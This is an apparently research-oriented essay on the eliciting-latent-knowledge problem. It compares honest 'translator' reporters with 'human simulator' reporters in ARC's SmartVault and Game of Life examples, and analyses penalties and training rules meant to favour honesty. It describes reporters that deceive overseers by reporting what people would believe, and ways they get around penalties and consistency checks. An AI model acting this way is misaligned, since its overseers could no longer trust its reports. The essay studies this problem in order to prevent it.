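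For a finite list of questions, people can set a lower ceiling on the reporter's length. They can break each question into simpler ones until every remaining question asks for something the predictor stores directly, then add up the lengths of the programs that combine the answers. The SmartVault's owners might need only the question about the diamond and a few follow-ups. But this assumes that a short program can read the basic facts off the predictor. If the predictor stores nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "wall", people never reach a question that the reporter can answer directly, and the translation problem remains.

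### Combining length and running time

Demski proposed a definition of knowledge that counts both length and time. A program receives a record of the predictor's computation and returns two bits. One indicates whether the program can settle the question in this situation, and the other gives the answer if it can. If the program has length *K* and takes time *T*, the predictor has "*L*-knowledge" of the answer when

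*K* + log *T* < *L*.

The "can't tell" bit lets the program decline hard cases, but any answer it gives must be right. Without a requirement like this, the definition would be trivial, because one of two very short programs, "always yes" and "always no", is right about any single situation. Demski notes that a program could still meet this requirement by recognizing one particular situation and answering only there. He accepts this because a reporter that tells people more than the predictor knows isn't dangerous.

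His example of something that shouldn't count as knowledge is the contents of an encrypted book. Someone with a readable book about a fast sorting algorithm can look the algorithm up and use it, but someone with only an encrypted copy can't. A short program could still recover the text by trying every possible key, so only the log *T* term keeps the contents from counting as known. But that term grows slowly. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time adds one bit, so listing all 2^300 worlds of a 300-variable net adds only about 300 to the score. Such a penalty would do little to rule out a simulator that uses impractically slow inference, so using that slowness against the simulator requires penalizing time more directly.

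A low score also doesn't mean that the program is easy to find. Demski therefore considers a stricter standard, which he had not formally defined, on which the predictor has to know that it knows. Deceiving someone seems to require this, so a method limited to such knowledge might still prevent deception and might make the search for a translator manageable.

### What a length penalty has to search through

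Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, approached the search problem by modeling training as updating a prior over reporters on the data. The prior's probabilities must sum to one, so on average they must fall as reporters get more complex. A common choice gives a reporter of length *n* a probability proportional to 2^−*n*. If the simulator is 20 bits shorter than the translator, it starts about a million times more probable, and labels that both reporters match don't change that ratio.

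The 20 bits also leave room for roughly a million variants of the simulator that are at most as long as the translator, each with an added quirk that shows up only outside the training data. Excluding the standard simulator would not exclude these variants. A bound on the translator's length makes the number of candidates finite but doesn't improve the translator's rank among them.

Gao also argued that a training method has to take the particular predictor into account. Two predictors can forecast the same footage even if only one represents a theft behind a screen, so functions that translate one may not translate the other. ARC's sum-of-squares penalty doesn't depend on what the predictor's variables mean. In one version of the argument, a translator for one predictor could act as a human simulator when attached to another. A commenter objected that it would more likely produce gibberish,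 which seems right for predictors with very different internals. But Gao's conclusion doesn't depend on the translator becoming a simulator. If a short simulator fits the labels for every predictor and the correct translation differs between predictors, a preference for short reporters doesn't steer training toward the translation that matches its predictor.

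## How much computation it takes to infer what labelers would conclude

ARC finds the claim that inference is slow the hardest part of the counterargument to answer. A simulator has to start from what labelers see and infer what caused it. The predictor has already computed those causes to forecast the footage, so a translator can use the result. The computation this saves has no fixed limit, unlike the saving in bits, and Christiano and colleagues think it could keep growing as AI systems get bigger.

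The translator isn't automatically faster than the simulator, however. If the predictor's net had 10^13 variables, answering almost any question might mean looking at a great many of them, which would take a long time even if the reporter did very little with each. As the predictor grew, a simulator with a fixed running time would eventually be faster than the translator, just as it would eventually be shorter. But the simulator's running time isn't fixed if it has to do as much inference as its available compute allows. Whether it has to do that much depends on who writes the labels.

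### Labels from someone who knows the trick

ARC considers having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the labels, so that the labels capture what an ordinary onlooker would miss. This operator doesn't have to work out from the footage what happened.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. In ARC's example, the operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who sees the footage and the actions thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is working. If all 100 are equally likely to come to mind, an observer who checks three will check the right one only 3% of the time. A reporter that copies observers would therefore get nearly all of these labels wrong. The translator would get them right whenever the predictor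 had recognized the hack.

The breaker responds with a simulator that doesn't copy the observer's oversights. The observer would have understood the plan if the operator had explained it, so the human's model can represent the trick. A reporter that did perfect inference in that model would in effect check all 100 vulnerabilities, find the signs of number 9, and give the operator's label. Perfect inference takes too much computation, so ARC's final version of the simulator uses best-effort inference instead.

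Christiano and colleagues argue that this simulator fits the operator's labels as well as the translator does. If the predictor correctly forecast normal-looking footage from a hacked camera, it must have identified the vulnerability, and a reporter making the best inferences it can in the human's model would identify it too. If the predictor missed the vulnerability, both reporters give the wrong answer.

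The weak step is inferring what the simulator would identify from what the predictor identified. The simulator has the same evidence as the predictor, but it may need much more time, or more than a penalty on running time allows. ARC acknowledges that it skips some subtleties here and returns to them when it considers such a penalty.

### Repeating the search or reading off the result

Suppose it takes a million operations to check the footage and actions for one vulnerability. The simulator then needs 100 million operations to check all 100, which an ordinary computer can do in under a second. If the predictor has a variable for whether the camera feed is live, the translator needs only a few operations. But if the translator has to visit all 10^13 of the predictor's variables, it needs 100,000 times as many operations as the simulator.

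Now suppose the hack needs three vulnerabilities used together, and the simulator can recognize it only by testing the right three at once. The number of combinations is

(100 × 99 × 98) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 161,700,

so a full search takes about 1.6 × 10^11 operations. When there was a hack, the simulator finds it about halfway through the list on average. To conclude that there was none, it has to reach the end, so innocent scenes take the longest. The translator's work is the same as before, because the question is still whether the feed is live.

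The operator has to find three vulnerabilities instead of one, but the search becomes 1,617 times longer. With five, there are about 75 million combinations and the search takes 7.5 × 10^13 operations, which is slower than even the translator that visits every variable. Operators can therefore greatly increase the computation the simulator needs with modest extra effort, provided that the predictor still detects the hack.

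The simulator might avoid this search, though. If each vulnerability leaves its own trace, the simulator can check for each of the 100 traces separately. It also observes the operator's actions, so if the human's model describes the camera's software in enough detail, the simulator can run those actions through the description and find that the feed freezes, without considering any list of tricks. This is reasoning from causes to effects, which is the easy direction in a Bayes net. The simulator has to search when it doesn't observe the cause, for example because the operator planted a device off camera, or when the human's model contains only a list of known tricks and doesn't describe how the software works.

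### What the hardness results establish

*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) summarizes the main results on how hard inference in Bayes nets is in general. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, which means that any method that was always fast could also be used to quickly solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most researchers believe that no such method exists.

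The proof encodes one of these puzzles as a net. Suppose a vault has 300 switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and an alarm that sounds only if the switches satisfy a long list of conditions such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 19 is off, or switch 230 is on". Any one setting of the switches is easy to check, but the probability that the alarm sounds is above zero only if some setting satisfies every condition. Anyone who can calculate that probability can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

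Approximate inference is also hard in the worst case. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that guaranteeing an estimate within a fixed distance of the true probability, or within a fixed ratio of it, is NP-hard. Random sampling methods that succeed only with high probability can't do this quickly either, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. According to *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997), approximation is NP-hard even when only one variable is observed. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that finding the single most probable explanation of the evidence is NP-hard too, a problem similar to working out which trick a thief used.

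These results are about methods that must work on every possible net, but the simulator has to work on only one net, the human's model, and only on the questions that come up in training. Inference time depends heavily on how densely the variables in that net are connected. Gao (2012) notes in *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* that the time for inference in a tree-shaped net grows in proportion to the net's size. In other nets, the time for standard exact methods grows exponentially with the treewidth, which measures how far the net is from being a tree. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) cites work suggesting that this exponential growth may be unavoidable.

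Inference in a net with 100,000 yes-or-no variables and treewidth *w* takes roughly 100,000 × 2^(*w*+1) operations. A treewidth of 20 requires 2 × 10^11 operations, which is feasible, but a treewidth of 100 requires 2.5 × 10^35, which isn't. Nobody knows the treewidth of a person's model of the world, though only the part relevant to the question matters.

Dagum and Luby also found a condition under which approximation is fast. For each value a variable can take, they divide the highest probability of that value by the lowest, across all settings of the variables it depends on. Their sampling method works in reasonable time if the largest of these ratios isn't too big for the size of the net. Rare events don't by themselves make the ratio large. If theft has a 1% chance and depends on nothing else, its ratio is one. The ratio gets large when other variables almost completely determine a variable.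 In the earlier two-variable example, the camera shows an empty pedestal with probability 0.999 if the diamond is gone and never if it is there, so the ratio is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Huggins concludes that near-determinism is what makes inference hard. This is relevant to the vault because software, locks and encryption are all close to deterministic, and sophisticated thieves would exploit them. But inference isn't necessarily hard in a net that fails the condition. The two-variable example fails it, and inference there takes only one line of arithmetic.

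Rare explanations cause a separate problem for the simplest kind of sampling, in which the simulator draws random scenarios from the human's model and keeps those that match the footage. In the same example, the diamond is gone in about 1 in 100,000 of the matching scenarios, so the simulator would need about ten million matching scenarios to see 100 in which it is gone. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) describes probabilities near zero as a difficulty for sampling methods of this type. But if the simulator only has to report whether the diamond is probably safe, a few hundred samples would be enough, because it doesn't need a precise estimate of such a small probability.

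A real net for medical diagnosis has much the same shape as the search for vulnerabilities. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011) describes this large net, which connects diseases to findings such as symptoms. General exact methods are infeasible on it, and even an exact method designed for it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of findings the patient has, so researchers turned to approximations.

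If a net connecting vulnerabilities to signs of tampering behaved like this, inference time would depend on how many suspicious signs a scene contained. If each sign doubled the work, five signs would multiply it by 32 and forty signs by about a trillion. Scenes with nothing suspicious would be the quickest, whereas they were the slowest in the brute-force search over combinations. So the difficulty of a training case depends on both the case and the inference method.

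There is also direct evidence that some training cases are easy. When observers write the labels, a person has worked out each answer from the footage in a reasonable time, so matching those answers can't require an astronomical amount of inference. Operator labels can include hard cases because operators don't have to infer what happened from the footage.

### Puzzles that defeat both reporters

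Christiano and colleagues agree that perfect inference in the human's model is infeasible, but they doubt that the simulator ever needs perfect inference to match the labels. If the training cases are easy enough for exact inference, the simulator's running time doesn't depend on the predictor's size, and with a large enough predictor the translator is slower than the simulator. If the cases are extremely hard, the predictor may not have solved them either.

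The paper's example of an extremely hard case is encrypted text. Suppose the operator writes a note, encrypts it with a 128-bit key, and holds the result up to the camera. The operator knows what the note says, but a simulator that tried a trillion keys per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. The predictor receives the same encrypted text and can't decrypt it either, so the translator has no decrypted note to report. Both reporters get the label wrong, so the example favors neither.

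A case of intermediate difficulty might favor the translator. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which a very large predictor could conceivably search but a reporter with a strict time limit could not. As with a guard's written report, decrypting the note helps the predictor only if the note affects the footage. Suppose a guard reads in the note which door to lock, and the camera then shows the guard locking it. The predictor could forecast the footage better by decrypting the note, but the simulator wouldn't need to decrypt it, because the later footage shows which door the guard locked.

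This difficulty extends beyond encryption, because labelers can often see the same effects that lead the predictor to work out a hidden fact. Camera tampering is an important exception, because it makes a theft look like an ordinary night. The predictor has to recognize the hack to forecast that footage, but the footage gives the simulator little help in finding the hack.

ARC finds this approach more hopeful than the ones it had considered before. ARC can't rule out that someone could build a dataset on which the translator is fast enough, compared with the simulator, for training to select it.

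### What the training cases must be like

A training case favors the translator on running time only if someone knows the right label, the predictor has already computed the answer, and recomputing it from the observations takes longer than translating it. The cases discussed so far compare as follows.

| Training case | Does anyone know the label? | Has the predictor solved it? | Is it slow to infer again? |
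|---|---|---|---|
| Theft in full view | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hack using 1 of 100 vulnerabilities | Yes, the operator | Probably | Slightly |
| Hack using 3 that must be tested together | Yes, the operator | Possibly | Yes |
| Note with a 128-bit key | Yes, the operator | No | Yes |
| Hack using physics unknown to people | No | Yes | Impossible in the human's model |

Only the three-vulnerability hack could meet all three conditions with a substantial difference in time. The last row describes the kind of case people ultimately care about, but they can't train on it because nobody can label it.

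How many hard cases a dataset needs depends on the penalty. Suppose a wrong answer costs one point and each second of running time costs λ points. On a hard case, the simulator can do the search or give a quick wrong answer, so it loses whichever costs less. If a fraction *p* of the cases are hard, the translator has the lower total when

*p* × [min(1, λ*t*_search) − λ*t*_translate] > (1 − *p*) × λ × (*t*_translate − *t*_easy),

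where *t*_search and *t*_easy are the simulator's times on hard and easy cases. The formula ignores the small amount of time that a quick wrong answer takes.

For example, let λ be 0.01 points per second, the search take 162 seconds, an easy inference 0.1 seconds and translation 2 seconds. Searching would lose the simulator 1.62 points, so it does better to give a wrong answer and lose 1. The translator scores 0.98 points more than the simulator on each hard case and 0.019 less on each easy one, so its total is higher if more than about 2% of the cases are hard. If translation takes 30 seconds, that threshold rises to about 30%. If it takes more than 100 seconds, the translator scores lower even if every case is hard.

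Making the puzzles harder stops helping once the penalty for the search exceeds the penalty for a wrong answer. After that, only adding more hard cases or making translation faster would help the translator. A strict limit of 10 seconds would instead rule out the search and allow the 2-second translation, so the simulator would lose a point on every hard case, however few there were. The translator would lose no points for being slower on the easy cases.

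This comparison leaves out a reporter that uses quick inference on scenes that look ordinary and translates only when something looks suspicious. It could be faster than the translator overall and still get every label right. Christiano and colleagues would count this as progress, since they think the hardest part is finding any task for which translation is a useful strategy, even if the reporter also does other things. But people couldn't simply trust this reporter, because a hack that exploits unfamiliar physics might look ordinary, and the reporter would then answer without using the predictor's conclusions.

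ARC has no general method for producing suitable cases. In practice, it suggests having highly skilled people devise inputs that require as much computation as possible from a bad reporter but are easy for anyone who knows what happened. It also considers consistency checks across many scenes as another source of hard problems.

### Matching the labels without simulating anyone

So far we have assumed that the human simulator does inference in the human's model every time it answers a question. But training only requires it to give the same labels as the humans, and it might learn to do that with less computation.

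A reporter could use amortized inference, in which a system learns a direct mapping from observations to conclusions. The system does the heavy computation during training and then answers each new case quickly, much as an experienced doctor recognizes a rash without going through every disease that could cause it. For example, the reporter could store a signature for each of the 161,700 combinations and look up the one that matches. At 100 bits per signature, this would add about 16 million bits to the reporter's description, so it would do badly under a penalty on length but not under a penalty on time.

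Training might also find a much shorter rule. If every successful combination ends by writing old frames into the camera's video memory, the reporter can detect all of them by checking for that one event. If operators nearly always choose from the same 20 vulnerabilities, the reporter could also exploit that habit by checking only the 1,140 possible combinations of three. Operators could break this habit by choosing combinations at random, but that wouldn't remove a step that all the hacks share.

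In discussing another proposal, Christiano and colleagues raise the possibility that a reporter could do a long computation before it sees any particular scene, then reuse the result for every question. A penalty on the time spent per answer wouldn't apply to that earlier computation.

The hardness results give some reason to doubt that a compact shortcut could handle every case of a hard inference problem, but they don't rule out one that handles the cases in the training set. People could test for a shortcut by leaving some combinations of vulnerabilities out of training and checking whether the reporter detects them. Failure would be evidence of a shortcut, but a reporter that passed might still have learned a more general one, such as the check on video memory.

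The rival could also reason in concepts that neither people nor the predictor use. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the real concern is any reporter that reasons on its own, of which the human simulator is just one example. According to the post, the direct translator can answer many more questions than the human simulator can. Many reporters fall between the two, able to answer everything people can and perhaps a little more, and all of these would get a perfect score in training.

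To explain why they would fail later, the post considers a question-answering system trained without a predictor, using only questions that people can answer. The system might become very good at those questions, but it would have had no chance to learn to answer much harder ones. A reporter that ignores the predictor's conclusions has the same problem, even though it is attached to a system that has already found the answers.

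If the post is right, the skeptic would have to show that every other method of getting from the observations to the label is slower than translation, and a proof that inference in the human's model is slow wouldn't be enough. One such method is whatever the predictor did, so a reporter that could repeat the relevant part of the predictor's work would need no more time than the predictor spent on it. That limits how much time the translator can save on any case. Proving that no faster method exists is also very difficult. Even the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution is unproven.

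Operator labels may make independent reasoners more capable as well. The post assumes that people can work out the answers themselves, and it notes that a system might learn more impressive abilities from answers that people had observed rather than worked out. Operators likewise know which trick they used without having to detect it, so training on their hardest puzzles could produce a reporter that detects tampering much better than any observer but still reasons on its own. It would catch more of the attacks that people can devise, so people would find it harder to construct a case showing that it wasn't translating.

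## A worked comparison in the Game of Life

In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, Christiano says the argument that the simulator is simpler doesn't feel solid, and suggests checking it on specific examples. ARC's 2021 report works through an example in Conway's Game of Life and gives code for both reporters. Their relative complexity matters because labels alone can't distinguish between them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback.

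### Cells, counts and objects

The Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three comes alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Nothing is random, so the starting arrangement determines everything that follows. Some small arrangements behave like objects. A two-by-two square of live cells never changes, and a glider, which has five live cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps and returns to its original shape.

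In Christiano and colleagues' example, the grid is the whole world and the predictor has learned its rules. The predictor starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid. To make a forecast, it discards the histories that conflict with what people have observed, draws one of the rest at random and reads off what people would observe next.

People in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain these counts with seven kinds of object.

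| Object | Live cells | Behavior | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | An Active object becomes Stable on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | An Active object becomes A on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | An Active object becomes B on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | An Active object becomes C on 1% of steps |
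| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | An Active object emits D on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column at speed 2 | An Active object emits E on 0.1% of steps |

D is the glider. When it leaves a block, that block's count falls by five within a few steps and a neighboring block's count rises by five. A glider takes about 4,000 steps to cross a block, and people can estimate where it is in between from the times at which it crosses the borders. Their inference works like the predictor's, but with histories of objects instead of cells. (ARC's code for this step starts from the predictor's prior instead of the people's, which is evidently a slip.)

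Neither people nor cameras are part of the grid, so nobody can tamper with the counts. The counts can still mislead people, because very different arrangements of cells can have the same count. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier write-up that ARC's report replaced, describes people who protect a region with thick walls of "still life", cells that don't change. An adversary turns part of a wall into "soup", a mass of constantly changing cells, while keeping the count the same. People still believe the wall is intact, and a reporter that reasons from the counts gives the same answer. The predictor tracks the cells, so its state represents the soup.

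### One question, two answers

ARC considers only questions of the form "What is the probability that this location contains this object at this time?" Suppose the question is whether a glider is at location (5, 11) at step 34.

The direct translator looks up the cell pattern that corresponds to a glider. It then goes through the predictor's remaining histories, checks whether the pattern is at (5, 11) at step 34 in each, and adds up the probabilities of the histories where it is. The human simulator goes through the same histories but extracts the block counts. For each history, it works out what probability people who saw those counts would assign to a glider being there. It then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to more probable histories.

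Let *w* be a history of cells and *h* a history of objects. Let cells(*w*) be 1 if the pattern is at the right place and time in *w*, and 0 otherwise, and define object(*h*) in the same way. The answers are then:

translator: Σ_*w* P(*w*) × cells(*w*)

simulator: Σ_*w* P(*w*) × Σ_*h* P(*h* | counts in *w*) × object(*h*)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the predictor has narrowed the possibilities to three histories. In the first (70% probability), a glider is at the location at step 34. In the second (20%), the glider arrives 40 steps later. In the third (10%), there is no glider, but a machine built out of cells changes the counts exactly as a glider would. The translator's answer is 70%. Now suppose people would be 90% sure of a glider if they saw the counts from the first or third history, which are the same, and 5% sure if they saw the counts from the second. The simulator's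 answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 73%.

The two answers are close enough that labelers would probably accept either. But if the predictor assigned 100% probability to the third history, the translator's answer would be 0% and the simulator's would still be 90%.

### ARC's two conclusions

To compare description lengths, ARC assumes that it takes little code to extract the counts, or to check a grid for a pattern or an object history for an object. The translator's length then depends on its list of cell patterns, and the simulator's length depends on the people's rules for how objects behave. ARC argues that if the objects had more cells, the list of patterns would grow in proportion, while the rules would grow more slowly. This seems right for the rules as ARC writes them, because if D had five million cells instead of five, its row in the table would change only by a few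 digits. With large enough objects, the simulator could therefore be shorter than the translator.

ARC's argument about running time is similar. The translator compares the grid with the pattern cell by cell, so its running time grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator checks whether object histories fit the counts. ARC assumes that people would observe larger objects in correspondingly coarser blocks, so these checks would slow down only gradually as the objects grew. With large enough objects, the simulator could also be faster than the translator.

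Both conclusions depend on objects much larger than those in the table. Objects A to E take perhaps 100 bits to write down as cell patterns, and checking one location for a glider means reading about 25 cells. The simulator needs the whole table and has to search through object histories. In the world ARC describes, the translator is therefore probably both shorter and faster. ARC claims only that the simulator could beat the translator once the objects are large.

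The earlier write-up reaches a stronger conclusion because it counts bits differently. It assumes that a system has to learn the real rules of the world to make accurate predictions, and people's model of the world to understand questions. Simulation then adds almost no bits, while translation adds all the bits needed to map one model to the other. ARC's later accounting seems fairer to translation, because a translator has to recognize gliders but doesn't have to model how often Active objects emit them.

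### Does the translator have to store every cell?

A large pattern can have a short description. *Additional Patterns* (2011) shows a moving pattern that leaves behind glider guns that keep emitting gliders, so the number of live cells grows without limit. A single gun of the best-known kind emits a glider every 30 steps. After 30 million steps it has emitted a million gliders, with five million live cells in total. The gun itself fits in a rectangle of 36 by 9 cells, so 324 bits describe it, and the number of steps takes another 25 bits. The translator could store these 349 bits and generate the pattern using the rules of Life, which the predictor already contains. This saves bits but not time, because generating the pattern takes at least as many operations as it has cells.

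The translator can answer some questions without a stored pattern. ARC's code looks up a cell pattern for each object a question mentions, but no single pattern corresponds to "Stable". The translator can instead check whether the cells in a region change at the next step. This check takes a few lines of code however large the region is, and it would distinguish an intact wall from one made of soup. So translation takes very few bits in the earlier write-up's example of a misleading observation.

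The translator could also identify an object by its behavior. Five live cells can be arranged in a three-by-three square in only 126 ways, so a short program could try them all and keep those that move one cell diagonally in four steps. For large objects this search would be far too slow, and several patterns might behave the same way. The Alignment Research Center later looked for a different way to avoid specifying the cells. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* (December 2022) tries to locate gliders inside a model by searching for the reason parts of the model's output are correlated.

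Some large objects have no such shortcut. One example is a fleet of gliders in formation on a square grid of a million sites, spaced ten cells apart, with each site occupied or empty at random. The fleet moves diagonally like a single object, but recording which sites are occupied takes a million bits. A fleet with twice as many sites would take twice as many bits, as ARC's argument requires.

But people have names only for objects that they encounter repeatedly. If the same fleet keeps appearing, an accurate predictor must predict it, and so must already contain the information about which sites are occupied. In principle, the translator could use this information to list all patterns of the fleet's size from most to least common, as predicted. At most a trillion patterns can each occur in at least one of every trillion locations on average, so if the fleet is that common, about 40 bits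 are enough to give its place on the list. The translator would also need the fleet's size and a short program to make the list.

No realistic computer could compile this list, and training would be very unlikely to find such a translator. ARC's sum-of-squares penalty wouldn't favor it either. Linear growth is therefore more plausible for the translators that training might find than for the shortest possible one. Christiano and colleagues themselves expect that the reporter can be compressed when the predictor is very simple.

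### How many histories the simulator has to check

ARC's analysis of running time leaves out the number of object histories. Let *W* be the number of cell histories that the predictor is considering, *n* the number of cells in the pattern, *H* the number of object histories, and *c* the steps it takes to check one of them against the counts. The running times are then roughly:

translator: *W* × *n*

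simulator: *W* × *H* × *c*

Both reporters go through all *W* cell histories, so *W* cancels out. But only the simulator goes through all *H* object histories for each cell history, so it is faster only if *n* is greater than *H* × *c*. ARC considers how *c* changes as objects get larger but in effect treats *H* as fixed.

ARC gives no numbers, so these are only illustrative. Suppose there are 10^6 object histories and each check takes 50 steps. The simulator needs 5 × 10^7 steps for each cell history, so it is faster only if the pattern has more than about 5 × 10^7 cells. A square pattern of that size would be about 7,000 cells on a side and cover some 50 of ARC's blocks.

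A million histories is a small number, because a single Active object can have more than that after 12 steps. According to ARC's table, an Active object can do one of seven things at each step: become Stable, A, B or C; emit D or E; or do none of these. Even if we ignore its random growth and the directions in which it emits things, it has 3^(*t*+1) − 2 possible histories after *t* steps, which is about 1.6 million when *t* is 12.

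Doubling the episode's length roughly squares the number of histories. If there are 10^12 histories and each check still takes 50 steps, the simulator is faster only if the pattern has more than about 5 × 10^13 cells. Checks could plausibly stay that short because each one can stop at the first frame that doesn't match.

Suppose the people's rules and the inference code take 3,000 bits, and the translator stores five patterns at one bit per cell. As the size increases, the simulator becomes shorter than the translator well before it becomes faster. The table keeps the simulator's length and running time fixed, although ARC expects both to grow slowly.

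| Cells per object | Translator's length (bits) | Simulator's length (bits) | Translator's steps per cell history | Simulator's steps per cell history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 3,000 | 10 | 5 × 10^7 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5 × 10^7 |
| 10^8 | 5 × 10^8 | 3,000 | 10^8 | 5 × 10^7 |

The simulator is shorter than the translator once the objects have more than 600 cells each. Between 600 and 50 million cells per object, a penalty on length would favor the simulator, while a penalty on time would favor the translator.

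### Faster ways to run both reporters

The simulator can reduce its running time in at least two ways. First, it can save its results and reuse them. A block has 2^1,000,000 possible arrangements of cells but only 1,000,001 possible counts, so many cell histories look the same to people. If a million cell histories produce only 1,000 different sequences of counts, the simulator does the inference only 1,000 times. Its average running time falls from 5 × 10^7 steps per cell history to 5 × 10^4, plus the time to look up a saved answer. The simulator is then faster for patterns of more than about 50,000 cells.

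Second, the simulator doesn't have to list every object history. Christiano and colleagues describe exhaustive listing as a simplification when they introduce the predictor, and people could also use better methods to infer what happened. The simulator could go through the counts frame by frame, drop the arrangements of objects that don't fit, and merge histories that have reached the same arrangement. If 1,000 arrangements survive each frame and each can change in seven ways, a frame requires 7,000 checks, or 350,000 steps. Twelve frames take 4.2 million steps and 24 frames take 8.4 million, so doubling the episode's length only doubles the time. But this method relies on the counts to rule out most possibilities. With many Active objects in the same block, far more than 1,000 arrangements might survive.

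The simulator may also need computation that ARC's analysis omits. ARC assumes that the counts are quick to extract because people designed these observations for themselves. But counting the live cells in one block means reading a million cells, and the simulator needs the counts for every relevant block in every frame. This is fast only if the simulator can reuse the totals that the predictor calculates for its forecasts.

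The translator can also save time by stopping at the first cell that doesn't match, so histories without the object usually take only a few steps. It could also check only a random sample of cells. If every other arrangement that occurs differs from the pattern in at least 1% of its cells, a check of 1,000 random cells will miss the difference only about once in 23,000 tries. The translator's running time would then no longer grow with the size of the object. An adversary could get past this check by changing a single cell, which can be enough to break a machine in the Game of Life. But the check would still give the right answers in training if the training scenes didn't include such sabotage.

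In ARC's game between builder and breaker, the breaker can choose a case that avoids these difficulties. The people's table can stay as it is, the episodes can be short, and the objects can be so enormous and patternless that training could find no description of them shorter than a list of their cells. The training scenes can also include damaged copies that force the translator to check every cell. The simulator would then be shorter and faster than the translator, so a penalty on length or running time would favor it. When ARC later assessed other training methods, it again argued from cases in which the simulator is "much simpler and faster" than the translator. The Game of Life example makes it plausible that such cases exist, but it gives little reason to think they are typical, because the breaker has to choose so many of its features.

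## Training rules meant to make simulation expensive

A plain penalty on length or running time applies to all of a reporter's work, so a simulator can be favored for being short or fast overall. A more targeted rule would penalize work that only the simulator has to do. ARC and the entrants to its 2022 contest proposed several rules of this kind. For each rule, ARC described a dishonest reporter that gets around it, but some of these reporters need much more computation than a plain simulator, and some have to do part of the translation.

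### Penalizing late variables

The simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator needs only the variables that represent the diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, then penalizing it for all the computation used to produce them.

With this penalty alone, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of its work without penalty, so the rule also has to penalize the reporter's own computation. ARC's pseudocode combines the two penalties. The predictor draws a scenario using a list of random numbers, ε. The reporter receives ε, the early footage and the actions, but none of the predictor's results, and is penalized for its running time. To use a variable, it has to recompute that variable and everything leading up to it, so using a late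 variable incurs a larger penalty than using an early one.

Suppose that in an hour-long video, a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond at minute 20, and the screen rips at minute 55. The translator can answer whether the diamond is in the room at minute 20 once it has recomputed events up to the theft. The simulator has to continue to the end to find out whether labelers will see the rip. If each minute takes 100 units of computation, the translator uses 2,000 units plus the work of translating, and the simulator uses 6,000 plus its inference. A larger predictor needs more computation for each minute, so the computation for the simulator's 40 extra minutes grows with the predictor, unlike its inference.

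But computing more variables takes so much computation that a reporter gains by stopping as soon as it can settle the answer. An honest reporter would stop once it knew whether the diamond is safe. A faster one would also stop, and answer "safe", once it knew that people will believe the diamond is safe. In ARC's example, a robber first rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond whatever happens, and will carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. Suppose the robber finishes with the camera at minute 10. It is then settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft may or may not happen, so the faster reporter answers "safe" after 1,000 units.

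Training would select this reporter only if it had some advantage over the translator. It would have one on scenes where the robber secures the camera and then fails to reach the diamond, because "safe" is the correct label and the reporter arrives at it sooner. The reporter would get a scene wrong if an operator staged a successful theft and labeled it correctly, but operators can stage only the tricks they understand.

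Several contest entries proposed other limits on what the reporter could read. The Alignment Research Center replied that the robber example still applies if the reporter chooses which variables to read for each scene, since a few variables about the camera may determine what people will believe. If people instead fix the variables for each question in advance, the translator may fail, because a predictor could store its conclusions as a list of statements whose order depends on what it detected first.

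Other entrants proposed giving many reporters random subsets of the predictor's variables, in the hope that some subsets would allow translation but not simulation. ARC replied that simulation may need so few variables that almost any subset good enough for translation would also allow simulation. This would hold only if the footage could be recovered from many different small sets of variables. If instead translation needs 20 particular variables and simulation needs five particular others, the two can be separated, but rarely. When each reporter sees a random half of all variables, about 97% of the subsets that allow translation rule out simulation, but only about one subset in a million allows translation.

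### Checking answers across many scenes

A simulator makes its answer plausible for one scene at a time. People could run the predictor on many scenes, ask the reporter the same questions about each, and look for patterns that make no sense. For example, if the actions in two scenes are nearly identical but the reporter describes tampering only in the scene where a person could see it, the reporter may be simulating people.

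Christiano and colleagues describe a subtler case. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault prevents it. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe in about 2% of scenes. Let X be an innocent-looking feature of the vault's actions, such as repeatedly accessing one memory location, which can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera. The predictor has learned this and assigns a 49% probability to tampering given X. People notice X but don't know what it does, so they put the probability at 1%.

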